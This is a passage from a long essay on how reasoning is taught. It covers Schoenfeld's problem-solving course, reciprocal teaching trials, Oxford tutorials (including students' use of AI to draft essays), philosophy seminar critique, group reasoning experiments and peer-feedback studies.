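so 1/r is a root of Q. The same argument with P and Q swapped shows that the reciprocal of every root of Q is a root of P.

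The approach that Schoenfeld dropped at the start would have worked for quadratics. If he had multiplied the "plus" root of the first quadratic by the "minus" root of the second, almost everything would have cancelled to leave 1, which proves the result in that case. It wouldn't have led to a general proof, though, because no formula of that kind covers all polynomials of degree five or more. He gave it up because he had stopped making progress. A student who saw only the finished proof would not know about this decision or any of the others.

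### How Schoenfeld taught control

After solving a problem, Schoenfeld held what he called a postmortem, reviewing the main decisions and asking what would carry over to other problems. For the polynomials, he picked out two breakthroughs. One came from trying examples that were easy to calculate, after more general ones had shown him little. The other came from asking what it means for r to be a root, which seems almost too trivial to ask. Students also gave postmortems of their own homework, and the class criticised their approach.

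Schoenfeld presumably already knew the answer to the polynomial problem, so some of the hesitation was acted. But he also invited students to bring hard problems to class and offered to try one at the start of each session, and sometimes he floundered. Students who have only seen worked solutions tend to think that experts don't get stuck, and to take their own confusion as a sign that they have no talent. Watching him fail could correct these beliefs, and it let students see how he decided whether to carry on.

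He then handed over the decisions in stages. When the whole class worked on a problem, the students suggested approaches and he chose between them, explaining why. Later they worked in small groups while he walked round and asked what they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help them solve the problem. The students came to expect these questions and began to ask themselves the same things. If someone had asked Tom these questions during his week on the aid statistics, he could have answered the first two easily. Trying to answer the third might have made him notice that Singer could accept everything Tom had found.

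Schoenfeld tested his teaching several times. In a 1979 experiment, seven students spent the same time on the same problems and saw the same solutions, but four of them also learned five strategies by name and saw where each solution used them. Those four did better on new problems, and recordings of the students thinking aloud suggested that the strategies were the reason. With groups this small, though, one unusually able student could have made much of the difference. In 1982 he reported on a month-long course. The eleven students who took it improved far more on his problem-solving tests than eight students who took a programming course instead. But students were not randomly assigned to the two courses, and Schoenfeld both taught the month-long course and wrote the tests.

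Schoenfeld's recordings of students provide more direct evidence about control. *Learning to think mathematically* (Schoenfeld, 1992) describes more than a hundred videotapes of students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60 per cent of the attempts, they read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened. After his course, the share was below 20 per cent. Students could reconsider more often and still fail to solve the problem.

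### The first tests in reading and writing

Palincsar and Brown called their method reciprocal teaching because the teacher and pupils take turns leading the discussion. Everyone reads a paragraph silently. The leader then asks a question about it, sums it up, clears up anything confusing and, where possible, predicts what comes next. The teacher leads at first and gives the pupils more of the work as they improve.

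In their main study, Palincsar and Brown picked 24 seventh-grade pupils who could read aloud well enough but understood little of what they read. Six had reciprocal teaching in pairs, for half an hour a day over about 20 days. Another six practised finding the answers to questions in a text, six only took the daily tests, and the last six stayed in their normal reading lessons. Each daily test had ten questions on a new passage, which the pupils answered from memory. In the reciprocal teaching group, five of the six rose from 40 per cent or less to between 70 and 80 per cent, about the level of average readers of their age. The sixth, Laura, rose from 10 to 50 per cent. The other groups hardly improved. Eight weeks later the gains remained, and the pupils had also risen from about 20 to 60 per cent on tests in their ordinary science and social studies classes.

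These are striking results for ten hours of teaching, but they come from six children taught by one of the researchers. Two of the comparison groups started six months later, and the reciprocal teaching group started with the lowest scores, so it had the most room to improve. Its members gained an average of 15 months on a standardised reading test, though two of the six made little or no progress on it, and the study includes no retest results for the other groups. In a second study, ordinary teachers used the method with 21 pupils in their existing reading groups. Scores rose from about 40 to 80 per cent, but there was no comparison group.

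Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, who studied how children write, found that beginners put down their first idea, then the next, and stop when they run out. Tom's list of objections to Singer has the same structure. Experienced writers also plan and revise. To get children to do this, Scardamalia, Bereiter and Rosanne Steinbach gave them cards with unfinished sentences such as "But many readers won't agree that…" and "An important point I haven't considered yet is…". The teacher first used the cards herself, thinking aloud about topics the children had chosen for their difficulty. One was whether today's rock stars are more talented than musicians of the past. She could hardly name a rock star, but a card led her to ask whether "talent" meant musical ability or the ability to entertain, which gave her a place to start. The children then planned essays aloud with the cards while the others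 pointed out problems, such as a plan that didn't fit its stated goal. Eventually they worked without the cards.

Collins, Brown and Holum report that the children spent ten times as long on planning as before, and thought about their plans more than other children did, even without the cards. Judges rated the content of their essays higher when the children had unlimited time to plan. In separate studies of revision, similar prompts led children to change their ideas ten times as often. Much of this shows that the children followed the prompts, but the judges' ratings are better evidence that doing so was worthwhile.

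The founding cases covered reading, writing and mathematics, but not philosophy. The essay cards come closest, since a philosopher could use nearly all of them. Schoenfeld could test his conjecture in a minute with a new pair of quadratics, and Charles's teacher could check Charles's question against the paragraph, but a philosophy tutor thinking aloud about Singer has no check that quick, and a student could pick up her confidence along with her method. The studies also didn't test whether students got better at choosing problems.

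### Smaller effects in later studies

Other researchers soon tried reciprocal teaching. Rosenshine and Meister (1994), in *Reciprocal Teaching*, reviewed 16 studies and found a median effect size of 0.88 when researchers wrote their own comprehension tests, but 0.32 on standardised tests. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller effect puts the average pupil taught this way above about 63 per cent of the comparison group. Researchers' own tests probably resemble the lessons more closely, so part of the larger effect may come from practice at that sort of test. An earlier version of the review (1993), of 19 studies, found that results were mostly not statistically significant for below-average students, the group the method was meant for. Results were better when teachers explicitly explained the strategies before the dialogues began.

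What Works Clearinghouse's *Reciprocal Teaching* (2010), a review for the US Department of Education, applied stricter quality standards, which only 6 of the 164 studies it considered met. In those six, reciprocal teaching moved a typical student up 6 percentile points on average, but individual results ranged from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 42.

The largest recent test was a randomised trial in 295 English primary schools, reported by Torres Blas, Forsyth and colleagues (2026) in *Reciprocal Reading effectiveness trial*. It tested a version for pupils aged 9 to 11 who read words accurately but had trouble understanding them. School staff taught them in groups of four to eight, twice a week for at least 12 weeks. Among 3,878 pupils, the effect on reading was g = 0.055, and the data were compatible with effects from −0.014 to 0.124. The effect on understanding whole passages, the main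 aim, was 0.027. A 2019 trial in 98 schools, with closer support from the developers, had found an effect of 0.14 on overall reading.

The pupils in the English trial had about as many hours of teaching as Palincsar and Brown's, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the difference. But they were in larger groups, so each child had fewer turns and the teacher had less chance to adjust her help as Charles's teacher had. Some comparison schools also used other reading programmes. The estimated effect was about twice as large for pupils who had at least 20 sessions within 12 weeks, at 0.104 rather than 0.055. This doesn't show that intensity matters, as the funder's summary, the Education Endowment Foundation's *FFT Reciprocal Reading*, suggests, because the method behind the estimate assumes that the programme did nothing for everyone else. The larger figure is 0.055 divided by 0.53, the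 approximate proportion of pupils who had the full course.

Reciprocal teaching is only one application of the model, and success at teaching control strategies may depend on the subject and the age of the students. *Long-Term Effects of Metacognitive Strategy Instruction on Student Academic Performance* pools 48 programmes that taught students to plan and monitor their own work. The average effect was g = 0.50 straight after the teaching and 0.63 at a later test, so the benefit did not fade. On the model as a whole, Dennen and Burner concluded that teachers can build its methods into courses with good results, but they called for more systematic research. Shah and Soosai reviewed computing courses and found better pass rates, but the approach was hard to use where each instructor had many students.

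### Does the skill stay where it was learned?

In *Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning* (1989), Brown, Collins and Duguid gave the model a more ambitious theory. They argued that knowledge is partly a product of the activity and setting in which people learn and use it, so schools can't teach it as a set of abstract rules. One of their examples, from the anthropologist Jean Lave, is a man on a diet who had to serve three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. He had taken calculus at college, but instead of multiplying the fractions, he filled a cup two-thirds full, tipped the cheese onto a board, patted it into a circle, cut it into quarters and served three.

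The cognitive psychologists John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon objected in 1996 that such cases show only that some knowledge is tied to its setting. The dieter's method was clever, but multiplying the fractions also gives half a cup, and the same calculation works for petrol or money. Anderson and colleagues pointed to experiments in which abstract teaching helped people in new situations. In one from 1908, boys practised throwing darts at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light did much better when the experimenters changed the depth. In another, beginners who read a short explanation of what to look for could tell male from female chicks in photographs as well as experts could, a skill that normally takes years of practice. Anderson and colleagues also denied that people always learn best in complex, social settings, since practising one part of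 a skill alone is often more efficient.

James Greeno replied in 1997 that they had attacked claims that supporters of situated learning need not make. In his view, the theory is consistent with people using what they know elsewhere, and its supporters study which features of an activity help people do so. In 2000 the four published an article together that set out points they agreed on, including that learning can carry over to new settings and that both individual and social approaches to studying it are worthwhile.

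Cognitive apprenticeship needs only the moderate version of the theory. If skills never transferred beyond the setting where they were learned, Schoenfeld's classroom would be a poor place to learn mathematics. Matuschak notes in *Cognitive apprenticeship* that the model keeps learners in school, away from the people who do the work for a living. Collins, Brown and Holum expected skills to transfer if teachers varied the tasks and pointed out what the tasks had in common. Anderson and colleagues similarly recommended combining abstract explanation with concrete examples. Tom would need several arguments that move from one case to a principle, and someone to tell him what those arguments have in common.

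### How much help should beginners get?

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark raised another objection in 2006. They argued that teaching with minimal guidance, such as discovery learning and problem-based learning, fails because people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner who has to search for a solution uses up that capacity on the search and remembers little afterwards. In many experiments, beginners who studied worked examples learned more than those who solved the same problems unaided. Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that good problem-based teaching isn't minimally guided, because teachers provide a great deal of scaffolding.

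Cognitive apprenticeship mostly escapes the objection, because it starts with demonstration and close support. Kirschner himself seems to agree, since he and Hendrick recommend the method in *"Cognitive Apprenticeship" Revisited* (2020) and say that teachers need to make the reasoning behind a task explicit. Schoenfeld's demonstration is a worked example with the false starts left in. A clean solution gives a beginner less to follow and may be better for someone who only needs to learn the proof, but it can't teach anyone when to give up on an approach.

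The objection has more force against exploration, where the student must find both the problem and a way to solve it. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark accepted that guidance matters less once learners know enough to guide themselves, which is also the reasoning behind fading. Charles asked questions several times a day, and his teacher could tell from them that he was ready. A philosophy student choosing her own topic may take months to learn that she chose badly, and her supervisor may not know any sooner.

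## What happens in an Oxford tutorial, and what does it train?

An Oxford tutor sets a question, the student answers it in an essay, and they meet to discuss what is wrong with the answer. A student who picks a bad line of argument therefore usually finds out within a week or so. Then they start again with a new question, perhaps a hundred times in a three-year degree.

### A week's work on one question

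Suppose the tutor asks Tom, "Does Singer show that it is wrong not to give to famine relief?" She sends him a reading list with Singer's article and half a dozen replies to it. He may not have heard a lecture on the subject. He has to decide alone which replies matter, what he thinks and what to leave out. *Teaching and learning*, a chapter in the 1997 report of a University of Oxford commission of inquiry, describes a 1996 survey in which humanities students spent an average of 14 hours preparing for each tutorial. Most tutorials had one or two students.

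Some tutors collect the essay beforehand, but Tom's prefers the older custom, in which the student reads it aloud and the tutor interrupts. Tom gets as far as "People who have earned their money have a right to keep it, so they do nothing wrong if they don't give it away." She asks what he means by a right to keep it. He says nobody may take it from them.

"Does the man at the pond have a right to keep his suit?" she asks. Tom says of course he does, because it's his suit. "So nobody may pull it off him and throw it in the water. Does he do anything wrong if he stays on the bank to keep it dry?" Tom admits that the man does.

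He tries to defend the sentence by saying he meant a stronger right, to do whatever you like with what you own. "Then your conclusion follows," says the tutor, "but Singer thinks nobody has a right like that, and you haven't given him a reason to change his mind." Tom thinks for a while, then says that perhaps he was really worried about taxes, because a government shouldn't make people give even if they ought to. The tutor says this is a different question from the one she set, and possibly a better one, and she makes it next week's essay.

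Tom's premise was ambiguous. If it means that nobody may take the money, most people would accept it, but it doesn't show that keeping the money is all right. If it means that owners may do as they like, it does show that keeping the money is all right, but it assumes what Singer denies. Tom had switched from one meaning to the other without noticing. The tutor got him to find the mistake himself by making him commit to one meaning at a time.

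### Coaching without much demonstration

This tutorial mainly uses two of the six methods of cognitive apprenticeship, coaching and articulation. The tutor's questions work as hints, and Tom has to put into words what he meant. But the coaching comes late, as it did with the homework in Schoenfeld's course. If Tom spent ten of his 14 hours on aid statistics, the tutor sees only the dull page about aid that resulted.

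Modelling is often missing. Tutors rarely write an essay in front of their students, or read an unfamiliar article aloud and say where they get lost. Tom can see that his tutor went straight to the word "right", but not what made her suspicious of it. Exploration is also limited, because the tutor normally chooses the question. Tom gets plenty of practice choosing a line of argument, but much less deciding what is worth arguing about.

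Some tutors demonstrate their reasoning. For *Variation in Academics' Accounts of Tutorials* (2006), Ashwin interviewed 20 Oxford tutors, two from each of ten subjects. A life scientist had students ask questions that the tutor hadn't seen in advance, then answered them step by step so that the students could follow the reasoning. A social scientist, by contrast, tried to "fade into the background" and let the students talk. The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that tutors often do their best teaching in subjects they don't know, because they show the pupil how someone who starts out ignorant can tackle an unfamiliar problem. Palfreyman quotes this explanation with approval in *The Oxford Tutorial* (2001).

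### The price of an hour with a tutor

The modern tutorial took shape in Oxford's colleges in the nineteenth century, with Benjamin Jowett's Balliol as the model, and later became widespread at Cambridge. By 1966 the Franks Commission, which was examining how Oxford ran itself, feared that tutors were using the hour to cover ever longer syllabuses. It thought the tutorial's purpose was "to teach the pupil how to think" and recommended at most one a week. The university refused, and 30 years later students had about three a fortnight. The 1997 commission put this down partly to exams, since students and tutors both believed extra tutorials would raise marks.

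Palfreyman gives an Oxford tutor's load as 12 hours of tutorials a week. If students come in pairs for three one-hour tutorials a fortnight, each student takes up 45 minutes of tutor time a week, so 12 hours is enough for 16 students, not counting time spent reading essays. A lecturer could teach all 16, or 160, in one hour. Palfreyman estimated in 2001 that Oxford spent at least £3,000 a year more on teaching each student than other universities did, mostly on tutorials.

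Few universities can afford Oxford-style tutorials, and many use the word "tutorial" for something else. In a 2021 scoping review, which maps the research on a subject, Balwant and Doon found that researchers define the term loosely. Tutorials at the University of Sussex had 12 or more students, as Ashwin notes in *Variation in Students' Experiences of the 'Oxford Tutorial'* (2005), and Maastricht University in the Netherlands uses the word for groups of about that size. In *Tutorials*, a paper on what students and tutors think of tutorials, the word covers groups that solve problems together with a tutor's support. A finding that "tutorials" work, or that they don't, may therefore not apply to Oxford's.

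### What students think the hour is for

Oxford students disagree about what a tutorial is. Ashwin's 2005 study drew on interviews with 28 undergraduate volunteers. He found four views and classified each student by the most ambitious view they expressed. Eight thought the tutor was there to explain what they hadn't understood. Ten thought the tutor showed them how to see the subject as the tutor saw it. Seven expected help in reaching a new view of their own, and three thought student and tutor exchanged ideas and both learned something. A psychology student with one of the more ambitious views recalled leaving a frightening tutor's room feeling as if "you'd forcibly rearranged the ideas in your head".

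These differences probably affect what students learn. After Tom's tutorial, a student who expected explanations might write down that there are two kinds of right, which is true and will be useful in the exam, while one who expected to rethink the essay might check the other premises for the same fault.

Ashwin chose his sample for variety, so his numbers don't show how common each view is. He and Keith Trigwell later gave a questionnaire to 155 students at one college and found that those with more ambitious views of tutorials focused more on understanding when they studied and expected to learn more. Perhaps seeing the point of a tutorial helps students use it. Or perhaps tutors explain less to students who are already doing well and argue with them more, so these students come to see tutorials as arguments.

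Tutors disagree about the purpose as well. Of the 20 Ashwin interviewed, four described no aim beyond helping students understand concepts, while five wanted students to develop their own positions. The syllabus seemed to affect a tutor's aims, but long experience did not. The social scientist who liked to fade into the background also taught a course with a crowded exam, and in those tutorials had five points that students needed to take away. Ashwin relied on what the tutors told him and didn't watch them teach.

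The mismatch causes complaints. In the 1996 survey, many of the students who added comments said that tutors gave them too little feedback to tell which parts of their essays were sound. The University of Oxford commission replied that these students had mostly misunderstood the tutorial, which was for defending ideas rather than collecting marks, but it agreed that they should get useful written comments. Both sides have a point. Tom learned more from the questions about his suit-wearing bystander than he would from a mark of 58, but he still doesn't know whether the rest of his essay was any good.

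### What tutors teach and what they leave out

The most direct study of reasoning in tutorials, *Critical thinking in the Oxford tutorial* (Cosgrove, 2011), is small. Cosgrove interviewed three politics tutors and seven of their second-year students, and watched four tutorials. All four began with the key terms in the essay question and the assumptions behind them, much as Tom's tutor began with the term "right". The students said they had learned to do this for themselves. One used to answer the question straight away but now sometimes spent almost half an essay on what its terms meant.

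The students were much less sure how to judge an argument. When Cosgrove asked what standards they used, only one gave a clear answer, which came from formal logic. Another said, "It's just what seems more convincing." One of the tutors had good standards, such as whether the evidence supported the claims, but had never told his students what they were. When Cosgrove asked about this, the tutor said he probably should tell them.

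Cosgrove suggests that students learn the skills that tutors teach explicitly and tend not to pick up the others. The study supports this only weakly. All three tutors came from one department, where a contact had suggested them, and nobody tested the students' reasoning. Interviews are also a poor way to detect tacit skill, since even Ruth might struggle at first to explain her objection to Singer. A student who goes by what seems convincing may have excellent judgement or none, and you would have to read her criticisms to find out. Still, the tutor could tell students his standards in a few minutes, and this might help those who have none.

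One tutor's harsher complaint was that Oxford taught philosophy in an "almost entirely destructive" way. He said students learned to pick whichever reading of Kant would best show that Kant was incoherent. One student described a tutorial partner who did no reading but could still talk at length, and another had sat through most of one set of tutorials in silence while others argued. These are the opinions of a few people, but it is easy to see how a tutorial could teach students only to criticise. Tom found a better question because his tutor waited after showing that his premise was ambiguous. If she had stopped there, he would have learned only how to knock an argument down.

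### The defenders' case

Palfreyman's collection brings together Oxford tutors in subjects from law to engineering, and he acknowledges that they mean to defend the tutorial. The fullest defence he quotes is from a 1968 book by Will Moore, who taught at St John's College. Moore says that students find the information for themselves and the tutor acts as a constructive critic. A good tutor teaches a method, which students may then use to reject the tutor's own conclusions. Moore also mentions a colleague who looked in on a tutorial and decided that both people were asleep, and he acknowledges that tutorials vary a lot.

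This is a believable account of how a good tutorial works, but it isn't evidence of how much students learn. The collection's subtitle, "Thanks, you taught me how to think", comes from a letter a former student wrote after getting a good degree, and students who learned little are less likely to write such a letter. Robert Beck, another admirer, conceded in 2008 that admiration for the tutorial "rests on belief only". The higher education researcher Lewis Elton argued in 2001 that tutorials revolve around the tutor and may lead to deep learning only for the ablest students.

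The largest study at Oxford, reported by Ashwin and Trigwell in 2003, surveyed 2,330 undergraduates about their approaches to learning. According to Cosgrove's summary, those with a deep approach, which includes questioning assumptions and connecting ideas, did better in exams and felt better supported than those with a surface approach. But Oxford undergraduates all have tutorials, so the survey had no comparison group and can't show whether tutorials made anyone's approach deeper. It also can't show whether a deep approach caused the better marks.

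Comparisons between Oxford and other universities are subject to a large selection effect. Oxford takes students with excellent school results, and its tutors interview applicants in much the way they will later teach them. Students who do well in tutorials may have got in partly because they could already do what tutorials are meant to teach.

Oxford students also work longer hours. The think tank HEPI's *How different is Oxbridge* (2018) drew on surveys of 1,625 students at Oxford and Cambridge and 18,354 at other leading research universities. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported that the Oxbridge students worked 12 hours a week more and were more satisfied, though they thought their teaching less original. In a foreword, Palfreyman says the expense is worthwhile because students are more satisfied and put in extra hours so as not to be caught out by the tutor. He may well be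 right, but 12 more hours of study a week would probably improve anyone's reasoning, even without a tutor.

Students are less sure that their course develops their reasoning than that it develops their writing. In the 1996 survey, 90 per cent of humanities students said that their course let them develop their writing. Only 60 per cent said that it let them develop problem-solving and analytical skills, and another 28 per cent said that it did so to some extent.

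It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the meeting. Tom spends 14 hours on his essay and one hour talking about it. Students who wrote as many essays but received only written comments might learn nearly as much, or they might stop trying if nobody was going to question them. Oxford could have learned something about this in 1966 by giving some randomly chosen students the one tutorial a week that Franks proposed and leaving the others as they were.

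### When a language model can write the essay

Oxford announced in September 2025 that it was giving all staff and students access to ChatGPT Edu, according to the University of Oxford's *AI and academic practice*. Tom could now have a model write his essay in about a minute. The university's AI policy for 2025/26 and its briefing note for course leaders, *Developing categories for AI use in summative assessment and communicating with students* (2026), both cover work that counts towards a degree. Tutorial essays normally don't count, so tutors largely decide what AI use to allow in them. St Peter's College, Oxford's *Plagiarism and AI guidance for UGs and VS* tells students to ask their tutors before using AI and to acknowledge any use of it in tutorial work.

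The University of Oxford's *AI Guidance* (2025) for historians accepts AI for exploring a topic and for tasks that don't count, but warns that essays prepared with it will be bland and may cite works that don't exist. These objections get weaker as the models improve. A student of computer science and philosophy told Cherwell that they had uploaded a half-finished tutorial essay whose argument had stopped making sense. The student said the AI's continuation was "way better than what I could've written". They marked the passage in red, and the tutor didn't mind.

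The same student thought that tutorial essays are "more for you than for them", which is a better reason to write them yourself. The University of Oxford's *AI in teaching and assessment* similarly states that AI can't replace the effort of acquiring intellectual skills. Tom learned something from the questions about the suit because he had written the sentence about rights and believed it. If a model had written it, he could have given it up without changing his mind about anything.

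A tutor can usually find out by asking questions whether a student understands an essay, but not who wrote it, and a fluent talker may seem to understand more than they do. Suspicion of AI use can also harm students. One student told Cherwell that she "lost all confidence" when she stayed behind to ask about a topic that interested her and her tutor asked whether she had used AI. Tutors could instead have students plan part of an argument aloud during the tutorial. They would then know whose thinking it was, and they could coach students on decisions that aren't visible in a finished essay.

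## What does seminar critique teach?

In a philosophy seminar, a student has to defend an argument against a whole group. Suppose Ruth reads out a short paper claiming that Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond supports a duty to make one small sacrifice, but not his much more demanding principle. Another student, Karim, objects, "Suppose you pass the pond every day, and there's a different child in it each time. The hundredth will drown just as surely as the first. How could it be all right to walk past that one?"

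Ruth can concede, distinguish or rebut. If she concedes, she accepts that she would have to save the hundredth child too, and withdraws or weakens her claim. If she distinguishes, she separates two things that Karim has treated as one. Having rescued 99 children may not excuse leaving the next one, but having lost her job and home by doing so might, and her paper was about the total sacrifice. If she rebuts, she could argue that Karim's reasoning must be faulty because it would also forbid a surgeon who can always save one more patient from ever going home.

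The group then judges her reply. Suppose Ruth uses the surgeon example. Someone points out that exhausted surgeons make mistakes, so going home may save more lives in the long run. Singer could therefore agree that the surgeon should rest. Ruth gives up the rebuttal and relies on the distinction instead. Most of the group accept it, but the seminar leader asks how much she must have given up in total before she may stop. Ruth doesn't know, so she has a question to work on for her next draft.

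Karim may not agree with Singer at all. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Norms & Cancel Culture* (2024) quotes the philosopher Joseph Heath, who says one of the discipline's norms is that people can entertain a claim without affirming it. The format is also old. Medieval Oxford students rehearsed the arguments for and against a thesis under a master's guidance, according to the University of Oxford's *History of Oxford Philosophy*.

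### What a listener can pick up

Tom has said nothing so far, but he may have learned some standard moves. Philosophers often reply to an argument by showing that it proves too much, as Ruth did with her surgeon. A handbook could describe this move in a paragraph, but Tom has also seen it fail and knows why.

It is harder to write down which objections are serious. If Karim had said that a suit can go to the dry cleaner's, the group would have dismissed the point in a sentence, because Singer could just make the suit more expensive, but they spent twenty minutes on the hundredth child. After a term, Tom may feel the difference between the two kinds of objection before he can explain it. But he is learning what this group takes seriously, which may depend on fashion or on who is speaking. Like the Cambridge mathematicians who were slow to appreciate Einstein, he may not notice what his teachers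 overlook.

Ruth may also get into the habit of raising objections to her own work. If she imagines Karim's objections while drafting, she can find some of the problems before anyone else reads the paper. This habit is probably the most useful thing a seminar can teach, because she can keep using it when she works alone.

Seminar members get little practice defending their own work. In a group of twelve that discusses one paper a week, each member presents once every twelve weeks, while an Oxford undergraduate may have to defend an essay every week. Most of what seminar members learn therefore has to come from listening and raising objections.

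### Ryle's degree and Wittgenstein's classes

Oxford was slow to see that future philosophers needed such training. The University of Oxford's *100 YEARS OF THE DPhil* quotes the historian Robert Currie on the old assumption that an Oxford first degree gave people all the formal training they needed for original work. Even the doctorate, introduced in 1917, had students spend three years on a single problem. Gilbert Ryle thought this was poor preparation for teaching, since a lecturer has to deal with whatever students bring up. He proposed a new degree, the BPhil, that combined written papers with a short dissertation.

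The BPhil's first students started in 1946, and the degree soon supplied many of the philosophers who staffed Britain's new universities. Graduate seminars also became an important part of Oxford philosophy, especially those that A. J. Ayer ran after he returned in 1959. The BPhil's record is better evidence that universities wanted its graduates than that it improved their reasoning, because the new departments had posts to fill and Oxford probably attracted many of the strongest applicants.

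Ludwig Wittgenstein ran his classes at Cambridge differently. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who attended, recalled in a 1958 memoir that Wittgenstein used no notes and struggled with problems in front of his students. He questioned them and responded to their answers, but he did most of the thinking himself. Sometimes he fell silent for a long time, or said he was too stupid to go on that day. Tutors rarely demonstrate their thinking this way. Wittgenstein was really struggling, whereas Schoenfeld must have been partly acting with his polynomials.

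Wittgenstein's students copied more than his method. Georg Henrik von Wright, who succeeded him as professor, wrote that it was almost impossible to learn from him without adopting his catchwords and even his tone of voice and gestures. Wittgenstein himself thought his teaching had mostly harmed his followers' independence, and von Wright feared he was right. A student who has to answer Karim can't rely on imitating a teacher's gestures, but one who only answers objections may never see how an experienced philosopher behaves when she has no idea what to say next.

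### Criticism with a pencil

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, thought good teachers in architecture schools combined demonstration with criticism. In *Educating the Reflective Practitioner* (1987), he analysed a recorded conversation between a teacher he calls Quist and a student he calls Petra. Petra was designing a primary school and couldn't make the building fit the slope of the site. Quist laid tracing paper over her drawings and sketched as he talked. He told her to impose some geometry on the site, even an arbitrary one, because she could always break it later. Then he drew the consequences, and found new possibilities as well as new problems.

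Schön thought that Petra couldn't fully understand what designing was until she had done some, so at first she had to follow advice whose point she couldn't see. Quist could then tell from her next drawing how she had understood the advice. This doesn't always work, and Schön also described a student and a teacher who kept misunderstanding each other.

Philosophers usually criticise a paper without showing how they would revise it. When Ruth couldn't say how high the total cost had to be, the seminar leader could have put her sentence on a screen and tried out several answers in front of everyone. The leader might have started with an arbitrary limit, such as a tenth of one's income, and asked what it would imply on a day when two children were drowning. Schön's evidence that such demonstrations help is a close reading of a few conversations, in which Quist does most of the talking. Schön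 didn't measure what Petra could do without Quist.

### Do groups reason better than individuals?

Psychologists have studied how people change their minds when others give them reasons, mostly with logic puzzles. In one well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? Most people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need checking, since the rule allows any letter behind it.

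David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this type of puzzle to 143 American undergraduates in 1998. Only 9 per cent of those who worked alone solved it, but 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. If each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving it alone, the chance that a group contains at least one solver is 38 per cent for five people (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43 per cent for six. Many groups must therefore have found the answer by talking, even though none of their members would have found it alone.

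People in groups might follow whoever sounds surest. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tested this with a different puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

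Of the 87 Swiss students in the analysis, 22 per cent solved the puzzle alone and could explain why their answer was right. After discussion in groups of three to five, 63 per cent gave the right answer. In all 11 groups where at least one member had already solved it, the others accepted the right answer, even though somebody else had been more confident in four of those groups. The students then worked alone on two new problems, and 39 per cent got both right. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since no students practised without discussion, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

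Hearing people's reasons seems to matter more than seeing their answers. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a puzzle spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Discussion did not do better than explanation, however. In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds. The pupils discussed two of them in groups, and the experimenter explained the third. When the pupils later tried a new version of each problem, 55 to 57 per cent solved it if they had heard the explanation, but only 23 to 39 per cent if they had discussed it. Pupils who came across the right answer during the discussion did about as well as those who had heard the explanation. The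 difference came largely from groups in which nobody found the answer. A philosophy seminar can fail in the same way if nobody sees what is wrong with a paper.

These puzzles also have answers that people can recognise once someone explains them. On questions of perception and general knowledge, where nobody can demonstrate the answer, groups tend to follow their more confident members. The question of how much Ruth must sacrifice is more like those questions than like the puzzles. But a seminar also deals with many smaller questions, and some resemble the puzzles. For example, once someone points out that Singer can let the surgeon rest, nearly everyone in the room can see it.

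### Learning by finding other people's mistakes

Karim may have learned more from the seminar than Ruth did. In an experiment reported in 2011, Cho and MacArthur randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to three groups. One group rated and commented on papers by other students, another read the same papers without commenting, and the third did neither. Everyone then wrote a paper of the same type on a different topic. The reviewers wrote significantly better papers than either other group. Among the reviewers, those who pointed out more problems and suggested more solutions tended to write better papers.

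Patchan and Schunn (2015), in *Understanding the benefits of providing peer feedback*, suggest why reading wasn't enough. People who read to understand a text skip over its faults, or work round them and forget them. A reviewer has to notice a problem, work out what kind it is and think of a fix, as writers do when they revise. Practising on someone else's paper is also easier, because writers tend to correct their own mistakes in their heads as they read.

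Giving criticism may even teach more than receiving it. In a 2009 experiment by Kristi Lundstrom and Wendy Baker, students learning to write in a second language improved more if they only gave feedback than if they only used it. But Wu and Schunn (2021) point out in *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance* that the students who used feedback were revising sample essays, not their own. In their own study of American high schools, Wu and Schunn found that students who gave more feedback improved more on their next piece of writing. They didn't assign students at random, though, so keen students may both comment more and improve more.

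These studies measured writing in general, and an objection in a seminar is usually shorter and less careful than a written review. A seminar leader could easily make the objections more like written reviews by having everyone write down, before the discussion, the weakest step in Ruth's paper and a way to repair it.

### Twelve weeks of argument maps at Princeton

The closest thing to a test of seminar teaching in philosophy is *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), which studied a 12-week course at Princeton. First-year students learned to map arguments from philosophy papers. The conclusion goes in a box at the top, with green brackets underneath for reasons and red ones for objections. Premises that the author needs but never states get a dashed border. On a map of Singer's argument, the step that Ruth criticised would be a dashed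 box reading "Whatever makes it wrong to leave the child also requires much larger sacrifices."

Students spent the weekly three-hour class mapping arguments in groups of two or three while instructors walked around and helped. They worked on further maps for about five and a half hours a week, got comments on their drafts, revised them, and got comments again on the finished versions. The instructors rarely explained the readings.

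At the start and end of term, the students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The 105 seminar students got 2.6 more questions right on average the second time, while 56 other Princeton students gained about half a question. The effect size was d = 0.71, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. The seminar students had started with slightly lower scores, though, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5.

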